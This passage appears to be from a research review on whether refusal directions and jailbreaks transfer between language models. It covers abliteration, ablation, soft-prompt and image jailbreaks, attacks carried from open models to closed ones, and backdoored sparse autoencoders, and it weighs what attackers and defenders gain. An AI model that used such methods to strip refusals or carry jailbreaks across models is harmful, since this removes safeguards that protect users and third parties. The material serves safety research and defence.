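| Access | Activations of both models | Weights or activations of the target | Activations of the target |
| Text for the target to read | 250 paired prompts (Bosco and Srinivasan) or 12,800 paired activations (Sadeghi and Becker) | None for the direction itself; harmful prompts for SPECTRA's projection | 160 harmful and 160 harmless prompts (Chhabra and colleagues) |
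| Harm labels in the target | None if the map uses neutral text | None for the direction itself | Yes |
| Layer and strength | Chosen for each target | Usually chosen for each target | Chosen for the target |
| Tests for over-refusal and lost ability | Needed | Needed | Needed |

Fitting a map between models saves little data compared with finding a new direction. Bosco and Srinivasan needed about as many prompts to fit their maps as Chhabra and colleagues needed to find a new direction. Sadeghi and Becker needed far more text, although it was neutral and required no labels.

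Layer and strength settings don't carry over reliably either. Bosco and Srinivasan settled on a strength of 2 for the two transformers, 4 for the two Falcon Mamba models and 16 for RWKV-6. Falcon3-Mamba produced degenerate text when they used the strength and layer-selection rule from Falcon-Mamba. Their recipe for a new model reuses the procedure but recomputes the refusal direction and the detector in that model.

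SPECTRA still requires new computation, because Chhabra and colleagues choose the layer by finding the fine-tuned model's own refusal direction. The refusal direction was at layer 21 in the medical version of Gemma and at layer 31 in the original. They also tuned the strength for each model.

Testing a refusal direction probably takes more work than finding it. Han and Takahashi keep about 40% of their 12,538 benchmark prompts for testing, or about 5,000 per model. Most of these need a full reply and a judge's verdict, whereas computing the direction only requires the model to read 320 prompts. A reused direction needs the same tests, so even if transferring it took no work, reuse would save only a small part of the total.

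Reuse saves more work when the original measurement is hard or impossible to repeat. For example, a sparse autoencoder takes far more compute to train than a mean difference takes to calculate, and the target model may refuse to demonstrate the behaviour being measured. Reuse also helps a company that wants to share a detector without releasing the sensitive prompts used to build it.

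## Does the same transfer make attacks portable?

Transferred directions make attacks portable only to a small extent, because adding or ablating a direction requires access to the model's activations or weights, and anyone with that access can usually compute the model's own refusal direction. People who use a closed model through a website or API normally lack this access. They can reuse the wording of a prompt from an open model, but that kind of transfer works differently.

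### What a transferred direction adds

Sudakov and colleagues acknowledge that their method is limited because its maps need hidden states, so it works only on open models or for the company that runs a closed one. They also call the method dual-use, because a map that transfers a probe can also transfer a vector that weakens refusals. They recommend safety evaluations and access controls before anyone deploys it.

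An attacker has the access needed to transfer a refusal direction to an open-weight model but gains little from doing so, because computing the direction in that model takes a few hundred prompts, about as many as fitting a map between the two models. Refusals don't prevent this, because the calculation uses only the model's activations while it reads the prompts.

The measured effects of transferred directions also seem to give an attacker little advantage. Sudakov and colleagues treat an intervention built directly in the attacked model as the upper bound for their transferred ones. In Bosco and Srinivasan's experiments, a transferred direction sometimes had a larger effect than the native one, though incoherent replies may explain some of the difference. But someone with the weights can also use other methods, such as fine-tuning the refusals away, and neither study compares a transferred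 direction with the best of these methods.

Transfer helps most when the target model won't produce the examples needed to compute a mean difference, as when Zeng and colleagues took a harmful trait's vector from a more permissive fine-tune. This problem arises for traits that researchers measure in the model's own replies, not for refusal. It also matters less to an attacker than to a researcher, because an attacker who has the permissive model could use that model directly.

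Closed weights can also leak. Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, counts insiders and model theft among the realistic ways an attacker could get them. An attacker with the weights would have the same access as a user of an open model, and as little need for a transferred direction.

### Why a copied attack fails

An attacker without access to the target's activations can't fit a map, but might hope that a perturbation found in an open model works unchanged. Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, use two simple networks to show why this usually fails. The first turns an input $x$ into a representation $\phi(x)$ and outputs $w \cdot \phi(x)$. The second holds the same information in different coordinates, $Q^{-1}\phi(x)$, and uses $Q^\top w$ to compute its output, so the two networks always agree:

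$$(Q^\top w) \cdot (Q^{-1}\phi(x)) = w \cdot \phi(x)$$

Any change to the input therefore has the same effect on both outputs, but adding a vector $\delta$ to the representation changes the first output by $w \cdot \delta$ and the second by $w \cdot Q\delta$.

Suppose the first network has the representation (3, 7) and $w$ is (1, 0), so its output is 3. The second network swaps the two numbers, so its representation is (7, 3), and it uses (0, 1) in place of $w$, which also gives 3. Adding (2, 0) to both representations raises the first output to 5 and leaves the second at 3.

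If $Q$ is a random rotation or reflection in $H$ dimensions, the size of the strongest attack's effect on the second network averages about $\sqrt{2/(\pi H)}$ of its effect on the first. With 4,096 dimensions that is about 1.2%, and half the time the attack pushes the output the wrong way.

An attacker who knew $Q$ could add $Q^{-1}\delta$ to the second network and get the full effect, as adding (0, 2) does in the example. The fitted maps described earlier estimate this conversion, but fitting one requires activations from both models, so the attacker still needs access to the target.

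Gupta and colleagues tested whether attacks transfer between language models using soft prompts, which are learned vectors placed before a text in place of words. They optimised 80 such vectors to make one model comply with harmful requests, then used them on other models of the same width, which rarely became more harmful. But the attacks often transferred at full strength between 13 versions of one Llama 3 model, most of them fine-tuned on different data or for different lengths of time. The average cosine similarity between activations was above 0.9 for those versions and below 0.05 for independently developed models. Results varied a lot between runs, which Gupta and colleagues acknowledge limits their conclusions about language models.

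Images are a more practical case, because ordinary users can upload them. In many vision-language models, an adapter turns an image into vectors that go straight into the language model, so an image acts more like a change to the activations than like text. Gupta and colleagues think this is why two earlier teams could not transfer image jailbreaks between such models. In their own test, text jailbreaks did transfer, but unevenly. They optimised each jailbreak on two vision-language models and tried it on 14 others, where a single jailbreak could succeed on anywhere from 0% to 100% of requests.

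### What carries over to closed models

Text avoids the problem of mismatched coordinates because both models take the same words as input. According to *Risk Under Pressure* (2026), attackers typically find a jailbreak on an open model and then send it to a closed one. Access to the open model's activations can help them find the jailbreak, but only text reaches the closed model.

Prompts and directions may still transfer for related reasons. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, tested 20 open Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters. They gave each model 10,329 jailbreak prompts, sampled ten replies to each, and had a judge score how harmful and helpful the replies were. They define a prompt's strength as its average score on the source model, and count the prompt as successful on the target model if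 the best of its ten replies scores at least 0.5.

The study compared the models' representations on 10,000 harmless prompts. For each prompt, it found the 100 others with the closest activations in each model, then divided the number of neighbours in both lists by the number in either. An attack's strength on the source model predicted its success on the target better when the two models were more similar, and no highly similar pair showed weak transfer. Some dissimilar pairs also showed strong transfer, so similar representations don't seem to be necessary for it. The trend was tighter among models with at least 14 billion parameters.

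Angell and colleagues measure prediction with AUROC, which shows whether the same prompts tend to work on both models. It doesn't measure how often the prompts work, so it could be high even if very few work on the target.

They also tested whether they could increase the similarity by training three source models to imitate a target from another family, using the target's answers to harmless questions. The largest increase was from 0.28 to 0.42, which means the source and target shared about 59 of each prompt's 100 neighbours, up from about 44. Jailbreaks that were strong on the trained models then succeeded more often on the targets, even though the training included none of the targets' replies to harmful requests.

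This is good evidence that imitating a model makes its weaknesses easier to find, but weaker evidence that similar representations are the reason, because imitation also changes how a model words its answers. Transfer also didn't closely track similarity as both rose, which Angell and colleagues attribute to measuring similarity at only one layer. All the targets were open models, so the experiment only simulates an attack on a closed one.

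Sharing neighbours is a weaker condition than the one a transferred direction needs, so prompts could transfer where directions don't.

Angell and colleagues conclude that safety training alone can't stop this kind of attack, and recommend separate classifiers that check a model's output. Developers can update these classifiers without retraining the model.

### Removing refusal changes other behaviour

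People who publish "uncensored" versions of open models often delete the refusal direction from the weights, a method called abliteration. They usually present it as removing only refusals. Fafuła (2026) tested this in *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel*, using a task unrelated to refusal.

He compared a Gemma 4 model and a Qwen3 model with altered versions of each from a single publisher. Each of the four models read the same analyst reports on 60 Warsaw stocks over 18 weeks and predicted whether each stock would rise or fall, five times per stock and week. The four models made 21,600 forecasts in total. The original models never refused the task, so any difference between a model and its altered version is a side effect of the alteration.

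| Change after removing refusal | Gemma 4 26B | Qwen3 30B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of forecasts that a stock will rise | +12.2 points | +7.4 points |
| Stated confidence, from 0 to 1 | −0.008 | +0.109 |
| Length of the model's criticism of its own forecast | +4.0 words | +7.4 words |
| Words expressing uncertainty, per 100 words of that criticism | −0.95 | −2.17 |

Both altered models were more optimistic, in falling and rising markets alike, and neither was better at forecasting. Of Fafuła's three preregistered predictions, only the rise in optimism held up as registered, so the results in the other rows are more tentative.

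Stated confidence moved in opposite directions in the two families, although the change in Gemma was tiny. The side effects of removing refusal in one model therefore may not be the same in another.

The study covers one task, one language and one publisher's method, which hasn't been fully disclosed. It also has no control with a random direction deleted from the same models, so the optimism could come from deleting refusal in particular or from any edit of that size.

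Removing one direction may not remove all refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* reports that several refusal components remain after ablation.

Altered models can also differ from the originals in unintended ways. Fafuła had to discard one full run because the altered Gemma came with an outdated template that garbled the prompt. Shared interpretability tools carry a similar risk. *Backdooring Sparse Autoencoders* (Ahlers, Passon and colleagues, 2026) shows that a tampered SAE can change a model's behaviour while the model itself stays the same, sometimes with little effect on the usual quality measures.

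### Can training make refusal harder to remove?

Labunets suggests that refusal is easy to remove partly because refusals in training data tend to start the same way, for example with "I'm sorry". Training a model to produce a given first token pushes its final activation toward that token's output vector. If every refusal starts with the same token, every example pushes the activation in much the same direction.

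He measures how concentrated such changes are with the stable rank. This is 1 if they all lie along one direction and 8 if they are spread equally over eight perpendicular directions. For the first tokens themselves, it depends only on the most common one:

$$\text{stable rank} = \frac{1}{\max_k f_k}$$

where $f_k$ is the share of refusals that start with token $k$. Eight equally common openings give 8, but if half of all refusals start with "I", the stable rank is 2 however varied the rest are.

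Labunets tested whether varied openings help by fine-tuning OLMo 2 1B, a small open model, to refuse 40 harmless chemistry questions. The refusals used 1, 4, 8, 12 or 16 different openings, and for each model he used the first checkpoint that refused at least 60% of the questions. With more openings, refusal was spread over more dimensions of the activations, and ablating a single direction reduced it less.

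This is a promising result for such a simple change, but the experiment is small and uses artificial refusals in one model. Labunets tested removing only one direction, and an attacker with the weights could try removing several. He computed the direction from the same prompts he tested it on, which favours the attacker, so the protection may be somewhat better in practice. He still thinks varied refusals are unlikely to be a complete defence. They also don't protect against other attacks by someone with the weights, such as fine-tuning.

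Better resistance to ablation may not mean better resistance to prompts. *Risk Under Pressure* compared Qwen3-4B with a version that had extra safety training. The extra training made the model easier to break with the GCG attack at every amount of computation, but the two versions were about equally vulnerable to standard jailbreak templates.

### What portability gives each side

Whether attackers or defenders gain more from transfer depends on who has the weights. A company can read the activations of all the closed models it runs and outsiders can't, so only the defender can use a transferred direction on those models. Both sides have access to an open model at first, but the developer loses control of it once people have downloaded it.

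The clearest measured gain for defenders comes from Bosco and Srinivasan, who found in one pair of models that transfer improved harm detection when few labels were available. Defenders still have to test every measure they reuse, while an attacker can skip most of that testing and needs only one attempt to work. Experiments have shown that transferred directions can remove refusal from open models, but not that the transfer saved attackers any effort.

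If many models reuse one detector, a prompt that gets past it in one model might also get past it in the others. Bosco and Srinivasan tested an attacker who adapts the wording of a prompt to the defence. In Falcon-Mamba, the detector still flagged all 100 attacked prompts, and attack success fell from 15% to 1%. The same kind of attack weakened the detector in a transformer. Bosco and Srinivasan fitted each detector in its own model, so the experiment doesn't show whether a prompt that evades one would also evade a transferred copy.
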